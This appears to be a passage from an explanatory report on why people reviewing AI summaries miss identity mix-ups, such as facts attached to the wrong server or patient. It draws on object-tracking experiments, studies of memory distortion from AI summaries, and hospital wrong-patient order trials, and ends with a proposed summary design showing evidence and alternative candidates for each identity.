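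A company that runs an open model can read its activations, and so can the developer of a closed model. Customers who receive only text have to check it against records or rely on any warnings the developer passes on.

Results were also much weaker when a binding changed or applied only in part of the text. In tests on Pythia 1.4B, a later instruction sometimes replaced an entity's task. Telling the model that later instructions replaced earlier ones didn't improve its answers. On the trials the model got wrong, the probe found the right task only 31% of the time, close to the guessing rate. When a task applied only inside a stated part of the text, the figure was 28%. A probe of this kind may therefore fail on stale bindings.

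Neither probes nor source checks can catch an error that is already in the source. In one name match in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, the benchmark entry omitted "women's" from the name of a women's national cycling team. An agent flagged the pair, but a program that relied on the entry would have marked a correct name as wrong. The reported error in Minab was of this kind. Tracing the school's military label to the target database would have confirmed the label, and a probe would have shown that a model had read the entry correctly. To find the error, someone had to compare the entry with the building, or at least with a source independent of the database.

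## Why do people miss identity errors in what they are told?

Automatic checks miss some misbindings, which a person then has to catch. This is difficult because people are worse at tracking which object is which than where each object is.

### Knowing where without knowing which

In a standard test of *multiple object tracking*, a person watches eight identical discs on a screen. Four blink to show that they are the targets, then all eight move around for several seconds. When they stop, the person points out the targets. People can usually follow about four.

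Pylyshyn (2004), in *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*, also gave each target an identity, such as the corner of the screen where it began or a number shown inside it at the start. People who tracked the targets successfully did poorly at saying which was which, particularly when the identities were numbers, even though following a disc without losing it should be enough to know which disc it is. Some of their mistakes were swaps between targets that had passed close together.

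The numbers were visible only at the start, so people may have forgotten them. In *Tracking unique objects*, Horowitz, Klieger and colleagues (2007) avoided this problem by using cartoon animals that looked different from one another throughout. Eight animals moved among 20 cartoon cactuses, usually for 13 to 20 seconds, and people had to follow four of them. The animals then disappeared behind the cactuses, and the researchers asked people either to click on every cactus that hid a target or to find one particular animal ("Where is the zebra?").

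To compare the answers, Horowitz and colleagues corrected for lucky guesses and converted each score to a *capacity*, the number of animals the person must have been tracking. For the question about one animal, with *t* targets and *a* cactuses, a person with capacity *k* has this chance of being right:

*p* = *k*/*t* + (1 − *k*/*t*) · 1/(*a* − *k*)

The first term is the chance that the question is about an animal the person has tracked. The second term covers the other cases, where the person guesses among the cactuses that don't hide a tracked animal. The table shows the average capacities.

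| Version of the test | "Where are all the targets?" | "Where is the zebra?" |
|---|---|---|
| Different animals in each trial | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Same four targets throughout | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Same targets, less predictable duration | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Same targets, either question possible in each trial | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| All eight animals are targets | 5.8 | 2.6 |

In the second row, people could point to about 85% of the hidden targets but could find a named target only about 55% of the time. With eight targets, the figures were roughly 77% and 36%. The gap remained when people didn't know which question was coming, so they can't have ignored the animals' identities just because the question didn't require them.

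Each of these versions had only eight participants, and the exact limit depends on the task. In a similar experiment with moving drawings, Oksama and Hyönä found a median capacity of four identities. Distinctive looks also help people recover a target they have lost. Horowitz and colleagues found that people could track 3.1 unique animals but only 2.5 identical ones. This advantage disappeared when every target had an exact double among the other animals.

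These limits matter most to someone watching a live display. Suppose a person reliably knows the identities of two objects out of eight, and the display swaps two labels at random. Of the 28 possible swaps, 13 involve at least one of those two objects, and the person has no way to notice the other 15. Someone reading a written summary of eight servers has an easier task because they can reread the text. But they may know nothing about the servers except what the summary tells them.

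### When a report fits what people expect

An overseer who can't observe the entities must judge a report partly by whether it fits what they already believe. Suppose the administrator has read a summary that wrongly identifies Ash as the old test machine. The administrator looks at Ash that evening, sees almost no activity and takes this as confirmation. But a server that holds customer orders may also be quiet in the evening, so the low activity is weak evidence of which machine it is. The administrator would learn more by checking something that differs between the two machines, such as whether Ash holds any orders.

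Expectations affected both warship crews. Fogarty thought the crew of the Vincennes had unconsciously distorted the airliner's data to fit the attack they expected. The crew of the Gettysburg wrongly believed their identification systems were working, so the silence of friendly jets looked like evidence of a threat.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without looking for evidence against it. It can develop from a reasonable habit. An administrator who has checked 100 summaries and found them all correct will probably spend less time checking the next one.

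Research on AI summaries suggests that readers often stop at the summary. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites evidence that people who see one in their search results are less likely to click on the links that follow. This can be reasonable, since the summary may have answered their question. But the paper also cites a study by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of polarised social media discussions misled people into thinking the discussions were balanced, although they could have read the discussions themselves.

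### How a wrong summary affects memory

Someone who attended a meeting can check an AI summary of it against their own memory. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how accurate such a memory remains after a person reads a summary with a mistake in it.

The researchers first examined the mistakes that AI models make on their own. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised two 25-second animations five times. Both animations showed a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors. On average, they left out 51.6% of the details the researchers had classed as central, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Twelve added things that weren't in the video, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) notes that two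 short clips and a single prompt can't give a general error rate.

The memory experiment used the same two clips, which differed mainly in whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign. The analysis covered 328 American adults, who each watched one clip. A day or two later they read a summary that named either the sign they had seen or the other one, then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original video. Of those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one, which is slightly worse than guessing.

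Everyone read a summary, so the gap of 38.8 percentage points combines the help from an accurate summary with the harm from a misleading one. Both figures fit a simple model in which about 39% of people answered from the summary, and the other 61% answered from memory and were right 73% of the time. Under this model, about 84% would be right after an accurate summary and 45% after a misleading one.

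The experiment doesn't show whether the summary replaced people's memory of the sign or filled a gap for those who had never noticed it. Either way, a witness who has read the summary is no longer an independent check on it. If a manager asks someone who was at a meeting whether the AI's summary is right, that person may just repeat what they read in it.

Timing may make this worse, because overseers often read a summary just before making a decision. According to SmarterArticles, Loftus, Miller and Burns found in 1978 that misleading information about a road accident did more harm when people received it just before a memory test than just after the event.

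Telling people that an AI had written the summary didn't clearly help. According to Khusainov's *Erroneous AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events* (2026), a Russian report on the study, 46.3% of people who read a misleading summary and thought an AI had written it chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a professional transcriber had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) concludes that knowing about the AI gave no protection at all, which is too strong. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error runs from roughly 12 points worse with the AI label to 18 points better.

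The study tested wrong details in general, not misbinding specifically. The researchers deliberately put the wrong sign into the summaries, and no participant had to keep two people or two cars apart. Many viewers may also have paid little attention to the sign. Someone who made a promise at a meeting would probably remember making it, whatever the summary said. Other people at the meeting might be less sure which colleague had promised what, so a summary could influence them more easily, but the experiment didn't test this.

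A misleading summary may also weaken the accurate memories that could expose it. Deccan Herald describes an earlier experiment in which people who received misleading AI summaries or chats remembered less of the true information they had read and felt less confident about what they did recall. Sim, Eiger and Kohno's participants averaged 91.4% on the 11 less important questions, so the damage doesn't always spread to everything a person remembers.

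### Doctors who check AI drafts

Professionals can miss errors in AI drafts despite their expert knowledge and duty to check. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *NPJ Digital Medicine*, primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average.

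Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 participants dealt inadequately with the errors. Coconote's *AI in Patient Portal Messaging* (2025), a set of notes on the paper, puts the total at 20 participants, so the share was 65% to 75%. These figures may include doctors who noticed a problem but thought the draft was good enough to send.

PcMED Project describes the errors as factual errors and harmful omissions, and gives no separate figure for facts about the wrong patient. Those could be harder to catch. A doctor can recognise dangerous advice from medical knowledge alone, but if a draft says "your potassium level is normal", the doctor has to open this patient's results to check that the statement is about the right person. Some wrong-patient errors would be obvious, though, such as a reply to a man that mentions his pregnancy.

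AI models make identity errors when they answer patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Tse and colleagues in which GPT-4 handled messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. Some messages were written by a *proxy*, such as a parent, on the patient's behalf, and GPT-4 identified the proxy in only 76% of those. When it doesn't, it might write to a mother as if she had her son's symptoms. Pediatricians judged GPT-4's replies to measure its mistakes, so the test doesn't show how many a busy doctor would catch.

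### Evidence and a reason to look

These experiments show that people often miss errors, including some they could have caught from their own knowledge or memory, but none measured how often a reviewer catches a fact attached to the wrong person. To catch that last kind of error, a reviewer needs evidence of identity from outside the report, such as the original record, and a reason to check it.

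Sometimes the facts in a report don't fit together, which gives a reviewer a reason to check them. But a fact attached to the wrong entity raises no suspicion if it is plausible, and the reviewer may never open the right record, even when it is one click away.

In a made-up example, a doctor opens the patient's results for one draft in five and spots nine out of ten wrong-patient errors when they do. If nothing in the other drafts reveals the error, the doctor catches 18% of these errors overall. Reading those drafts more carefully wouldn't improve this figure. Opening the results every time would raise it to 90%, but would also use up some of the time the drafts were supposed to save.

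## How should a display show doubt about identity?

A doctor who never opens the patient's results can't notice that a draft reply describes somebody else. One remedy is to put evidence of identity on the screen where the doctor is already looking. Hospitals have tested several ways of doing this with thousands of clinicians. Those trials didn't involve AI summaries, so a designer has to judge which results apply to them.

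### Three doubts behind one number

An assistant could attach a confidence score to each line of its summary, such as "Elm has a backup from last night (72%)". The administrator can't tell from the number what to check, because at least three different doubts could produce it.

| What is in doubt | How the 72% could arise | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the fact is true | The backup is certainly Elm's, but there is only a 72% chance that it is complete | Restoring the backup |
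| Which entity the fact belongs to | The backup is complete, with a 72% chance of being Elm's and a 28% chance of being Ash's | Comparing serial numbers |
| Whether the source of identity evidence is working | The inventory lists the backup as Elm's. There is a 44% chance that the inventory is up to date, and otherwise the backup is equally likely to be either server's | Checking the inventory against the machines |

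The doubts also differ in how much of the summary they affect. If Elm's backup may be incomplete, only the line about Elm is in doubt, but if the backup may belong to Ash, the line about Ash is in doubt too. An out-of-date inventory affects every line that relies on it, so if one of those lines is wrong, the others probably are too.

Engineers who combine reports from military sensors separate some of these doubts. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) distinguishes imprecise evidence about what an object is from doubt about which object the evidence belongs to. It also allows for conflicting sources and for identities nobody has thought to list. On the Vincennes, the code 1100 was imperfect evidence of an F-14, but the bigger problem was that it came from another aircraft.

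*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* argues that military leaders would make better decisions if their displays showed uncertainty well, and proposes a way to measure the benefit. The common idea of fading or blurring a symbol as confidence falls has the same weakness as the percentage, because a faded symbol could mean any of the three doubts.

### Wrong-patient orders

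Clinicians who order drugs and tests by computer sometimes enter the orders in the wrong patient's record. Researchers count these mistakes with a measure called *retract-and-reorder*. A program looks for orders that a clinician places for one patient, cancels within ten minutes, and places for a different patient within the next ten minutes.

In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) confirmed 170 of 223 suspected wrong-patient orders (76%). They estimated that clinicians in four hospitals had placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year in an average hospital.

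Researchers have since used the measure to compare several changes to the ordering screen. An odds ratio of 0.60 means that the odds of an event were 40% lower with the change. Because these events are so rare, that is almost the same as 40% fewer events.

| Change | Type of study | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm the patient's name, sex and age | Randomised trial, 4,028 clinicians | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
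| Type the patient's initials, sex and age | Same trial | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) |
| One record open at a time instead of up to four | Randomised trial, 3,356 clinicians | 1.03 (0.90 to 1.20) |
| Patient's photo, emergency department | Comparison of orders with and without a photo | 0.57 (0.52 to 0.61), adjusted |
| Patient's photo, children's hospitals | Comparison of ordering sessions with and without a photo | 0.60 (0.48 to 0.75), adjusted |
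| More distinct names for newborns | Before and after the change | 0.64 |

Typing worked much better than clicking in Adelman and colleagues' trial. Typing may make clinicians think about who the patient is, or simply slow them down. In a study in five New York emergency departments, doctors had to wait at least 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, according to the New England Journal of Medicine. That study combined a delay with a confirmation, so it can't separate the two explanations either.

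Asking people to type identifying details can fail as a check if the details are visible on the screen. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* describes a prompt that covered about three quarters of the screen and left the patient's details visible behind it. A clinician in the wrong record could copy the initials and year of birth and pass the check. A good confirmation question therefore needs an answer that the person can't copy from the record being checked.

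American guidance used to recommend that clinicians open only one patient's record at a time, on the theory that switching between records causes mix-ups. Adelman led a randomised trial of this, *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), which covered 4.5 million ordering sessions, each a series of orders by one clinician for one patient. Clinicians limited to one record had 90.7 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, compared with 88.0 for those allowed four.

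This null result is weaker than it looks because clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66% of their sessions, so the two groups worked the same way most of the time. If extra open records raised the risk in the other 34%, the effect on the overall rate would be only about a third as large. The trial's interval allows for an increase in risk of about a third in those sessions, assuming they were otherwise no riskier. The trial does show that imposing the limit on everyone is unlikely to help much.

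The limit may also have done harm. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) write in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* that clinicians got around such limits by using a colleague's login or giving verbal orders. The updated guidance no longer recommends the limit.

A photo at the top of the record gives clinicians a chance to notice a mistake without interrupting them. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, compared 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department. There were 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders with a photo on display and 186 without. Staff didn't choose at random whom to photograph. The sickest patients were less likely to have a photo and also less likely to have a wrong-patient order, so the raw comparison probably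 understated the benefit. Adjusting for this and other differences lowered the odds ratio from 0.72 to 0.57. Counting sessions instead of orders gave 0.65, which may be fairer because one wrong record can produce several wrong orders.

*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found a similar benefit in three children's hospitals, but its figures suggest that something else was changing too. The overall error rate fell by 24% after the hospitals began taking photos widely. Only 17% of sessions across the study had a photo, so if the number of orders stayed steady, at most about a third of sessions after the rollout had one. A 40% reduction in a third of sessions would lower the overall rate by about 13%, roughly half of the fall.

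*Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a later randomised trial led by Adelman that provides firmer evidence. Clinicians saw no photo, a photo in the banner at the top of the record, a photo in a pop-up that they had to click, or both. All three photo displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders, and the banner and the pop-up did not differ significantly. A matching registry entry, Syfrah's *NCT03626766* (2018), lists 10,426 participants. AHRQ doesn't give the size of the effects, so the pop-up could be slightly better. Adelman thinks any small gain from adding it to the banner is probably not worth the extra interruptions.

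A display can make similar names more distinct. Newborns often have temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". Columbia University describes a 50-bed intensive care unit that switched to names such as "Wendysgirl Jackson" and "Brendagirl Johnson", using the mother's first name. The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. There was no control group, so other changes in the unit may have contributed, but the new names take clinicians almost no extra time. Distinct names would also suit servers that are easily confused.

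### What the hospital results leave out

Retract-and-reorder counts only near misses, the mistakes that clinicians catch before they reach the patient (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*). A screen that made clinicians less likely to notice their mistakes would therefore also lower the count. If clinicians place 100 wrong orders and catch 80, the measure records 80 events. If a new screen leads them to catch only 50, the count falls by 38% while uncaught errors rise from 20 to 50.

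This is unlikely to explain the benefit of photos, which give clinicians more chances to notice a mistake. Rzewnicki and colleagues also cite research suggesting that near misses have the same causes as errors that reach patients. But counting corrections would be a poor way to judge an AI summary, because people who find a summary convincing may not check it and so may correct fewer errors.

The trials also tested only the link between the patient a clinician has in mind and the record on the screen. A photo of Mrs Jones can help a doctor notice that the open record isn't Mr Smith's, but it can't reveal that an AI summary inside Mrs Jones's record gives Mr Smith's potassium level. The photo might even make the summary look more trustworthy. To catch that error, the doctor needs to see where the result came from.

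### What does "unknown" mean?

Some combat identification aids for infantry work like a small IFF system. A device on the rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If there is no answer, the aid reports "unknown".

How strongly an "unknown" reading suggests an enemy depends on who is nearby. Suppose an identification aid gets an answer from 90% of friends and never from an enemy. Among 50 friends and 50 enemies, it reports "unknown" for 5 friends and all 50 enemies, so 91% of the unknowns are enemies. Among 90 friends and 10 enemies, it reports "unknown" for 9 friends and all 10 enemies, so only 53% are enemies. A label calling the aid "90% reliable" would be true in both cases, but it would leave a soldier surrounded mostly by friends much too suspicious of the unknowns.

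In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, the researcher Greg Jamieson suggests that designers could communicate how reliable an automated aid is instead of trying to make it perfect. This makes sense when users can act on the information. In a simulated infantry task, participants did better with identification aids than without them, and a map of friendly positions worked as well as a query device. But when the positions were ten seconds out of date, the map became far less useful, even to participants who knew about the delay, since knowing that a position is old doesn't tell a soldier where the friend is now.

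People may also fail to notice how much a faulty aid affects them. In another simulation, errors in augmented-reality markings strongly affected participants' performance but had much less effect on their trust. In the experiment on memories of a road accident, telling readers that an AI had written the summary made no clear difference. A general warning that an assistant can make mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough, and a warning about a specific line, with a way to check it, has a better chance of working.

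### Changing the main screen on the Vincennes

After the Vincennes disaster, the official recommendations included finding a way to show on the large screen whether a contact was climbing or descending. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the commanders relied partly on people calling out numbers. With an upward arrow beside the airliner's symbol, they would not have had to rely on a caller who read out the range as if it were the altitude, and nobody would have needed to type the obsolete track number. The crew might still have misread the arrow under stress, but an arrow is harder to misread than a series of numbers.

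It would not have corrected the "F-14" tag beside the same symbol. Three further changes follow from what went wrong, but they are inferences and have not been tested.

- The identification supervisor's indicator could have shown how far away the reply came from, next to the distance of the selected aircraft. A reply from Bandar Abbas and an airliner well out over the water would have produced two different numbers.
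- The display could have announced that 4474 had become 4131. Later, anyone who typed 4474 could have received a notice that the number now referred to an aircraft 110 miles away.
- The tag could have listed its evidence, which was a single Mode II reply that a second query had failed to repeat. That might have corrected the impression that the signals intelligence room had identified the aircraft independently.

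The arrow's one advantage over all of these is that it takes almost no time to read, which mattered because the crew was fighting a gun battle and had only minutes.

### One summary, before and after

An administrator has more time. Here is the summary that cost the company its orders:

> Elm has a backup from last night. Ash is due for deletion.

Suppose the company's records also show that the deletion request was for "the old server" and didn't name it. Elm is the old test machine, but Ash has been running for longer. The company also had another server called Elm, which it scrapped on 2 March. A redesigned summary could look like this:

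| Status | Evidence that it is about this server | Age of evidence | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0417 (Ash)** holds customer orders | A program found the order database on the machine with this serial number | 5 minutes | None found |
| **0417 (Ash)** has a backup from last night | Backup record 771 contains its serial number | 9 hours | None found |
| **0522 (Elm)** has no backup | No backup record contains its serial number | 5 minutes | None found |
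| **0522 (Elm)** may be due for deletion | Request 88 asks for the removal of "the old server", with no serial number | 6 days | **0417 (Ash)** |
| **0522 (Elm)** has been idle since 2 March | Activity log for the name "Elm", using only entries after the name changed hands | 5 minutes | None found |

*Identity source:* the inventory matched the serial numbers of both machines at 06:00 today.

*History:* "Elm" meant server 0309 until 2 March. The activity log combines both machines under that name.

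*Before deletion:* ask the author of request 88 which server it meant, then state what you expect the server to contain.

The company never reuses the four-digit numbers, so a number in an old request always refers to the original machine. Staff can still use the names in conversation, and the history shows when a name passed from one machine to another. Without that history, the assistant might have read the log and reported that the current Elm had been idle for a year.

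An ordinary program has to fill in the evidence, age and candidate columns from the records. If the model wrote them, it could invent a supporting record as easily as it swapped the two servers. The program would have compared serial numbers and kept Ash's backup from appearing under Elm. Where developers can read the model's activations, the display could also mark a line for checking when a probe's output conflicts with what the model wrote.

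A "none found" entry is informative only while the inventory is working. If the inventory stops responding, the display should change those entries to "not checked" and report the fault at the top. The crew of the Gettysburg needed a similar notice about their failing IFF.

The final check guards against deletion by an administrator who has already mistaken one machine for another. An administrator who thinks Ash is the test machine will expect it to hold test data. The program inspects the machine that the command would delete, finds customer orders instead, and stops. Having to type the name "Ash" would not have prevented the deletion, because the administrator intended to delete Ash.

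Some of these elements have much better support than others.

| Element | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct names | Newborns' names, before and after a change | Tested on hospital orders |
| Recognisable feature always on view | Patient photos, including a randomised trial | Tested on hospital orders |
| Typing details before acting | Randomised trial by Adelman and colleagues | Tested on hospital orders |
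| Question that the screen can't answer | Clinicians could copy initials from the record | Inferred |
| Other candidate | The newest AI agents stopped when a search gave a count of two matches | Tested on AI agents, not on human readers |
| Age of evidence | Knowing about a ten-second delay didn't help in a simulation | Inferred, with a reason for caution |
| Numbers never reused, and a history of names | Track 4474, and GitLab's ID counters after its data loss | Inferred from accidents |
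| Evidence for each link | Misplaced range gate on the Vincennes | Inferred from an accident |
| Health of the identity source | IFF failure on the Gettysburg | Inferred from an accident |

None of the tests used the whole design, and its parts could interfere with each other. For example, a long history might distract a reader from the one line that shows another candidate.

### What the extra checks cost

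A prompt takes time on every order, including the vast majority that are right. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that typing a patient's details added 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman and colleagues' trial and 4.0 seconds for experienced users of the paper's own system. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how common the errors are.

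In the trial of open records, clinicians who could open four records had 161 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000 in emergency departments and 8 per 100,000 in outpatient clinics. If the typing prompt prevented 40% of these in both places, preventing one near miss would take about 1,550 sessions and nearly 3 hours of clinicians' time in emergency departments. In outpatient clinics, where mistakes are rarer, it would take about 30,000 sessions and 56 hours, or about twenty times as much. According to NEJM, the forced pause in New York took 1.5 hours of doctors' time per error averted.

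These figures don't include the effect of *alert fatigue*, the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings that are nearly always unnecessary. Salmasian and colleagues note that clinicians place more than 99.9% of orders for the right patient, so a prompt on every order would interrupt at least 999 correct orders for each wrong one. People who see so many needless prompts will learn to answer them without thinking.

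Even unobtrusive changes to a display may lose some of their effect over time. Wang (2026), in *Immediate reductions, uncertain durability*, followed a Chinese hospital for 46 months before and after it changed the default doses and menu order in its prescribing software. Errors in how patients were to receive a drug fell by 46% at once, and dose errors by 39%. Both then showed signs of rising again, though seasonal variation might explain this. These weren't identity errors, but a hospital or company that changes its display has the same reason to measure errors again a year later.

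Prompts can also malfunction. In the emergency department project, some clinicians placed orders without seeing the prompt, and others who misidentified a patient were locked out of ordering for that patient for the entire visit. The team fixed both faults, but a lock-out during an emergency could be more dangerous than the error the prompt was meant to prevent.

Questions to the user have a similar drawback, as the test of gates for AI agents showed. A display can keep them rare by showing one only when the records fit more than one candidate and the action is hard to undo. The redesigned summary includes a question about request 88 because both conditions hold. The administrator isn't asked to confirm that backup record 771 is Ash's, because the serial number establishes that.

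The same reasoning suggests that a display should show evidence of identity without interrupting when the user is only reading, and should interrupt before an irreversible act. An administrator may check the status of the servers fifty times a day, and would soon dismiss a prompt by reflex if one appeared each time. The same administrator might delete a server once a month, so spending five minutes each time to find out what "the old server" meant would take an hour a year.
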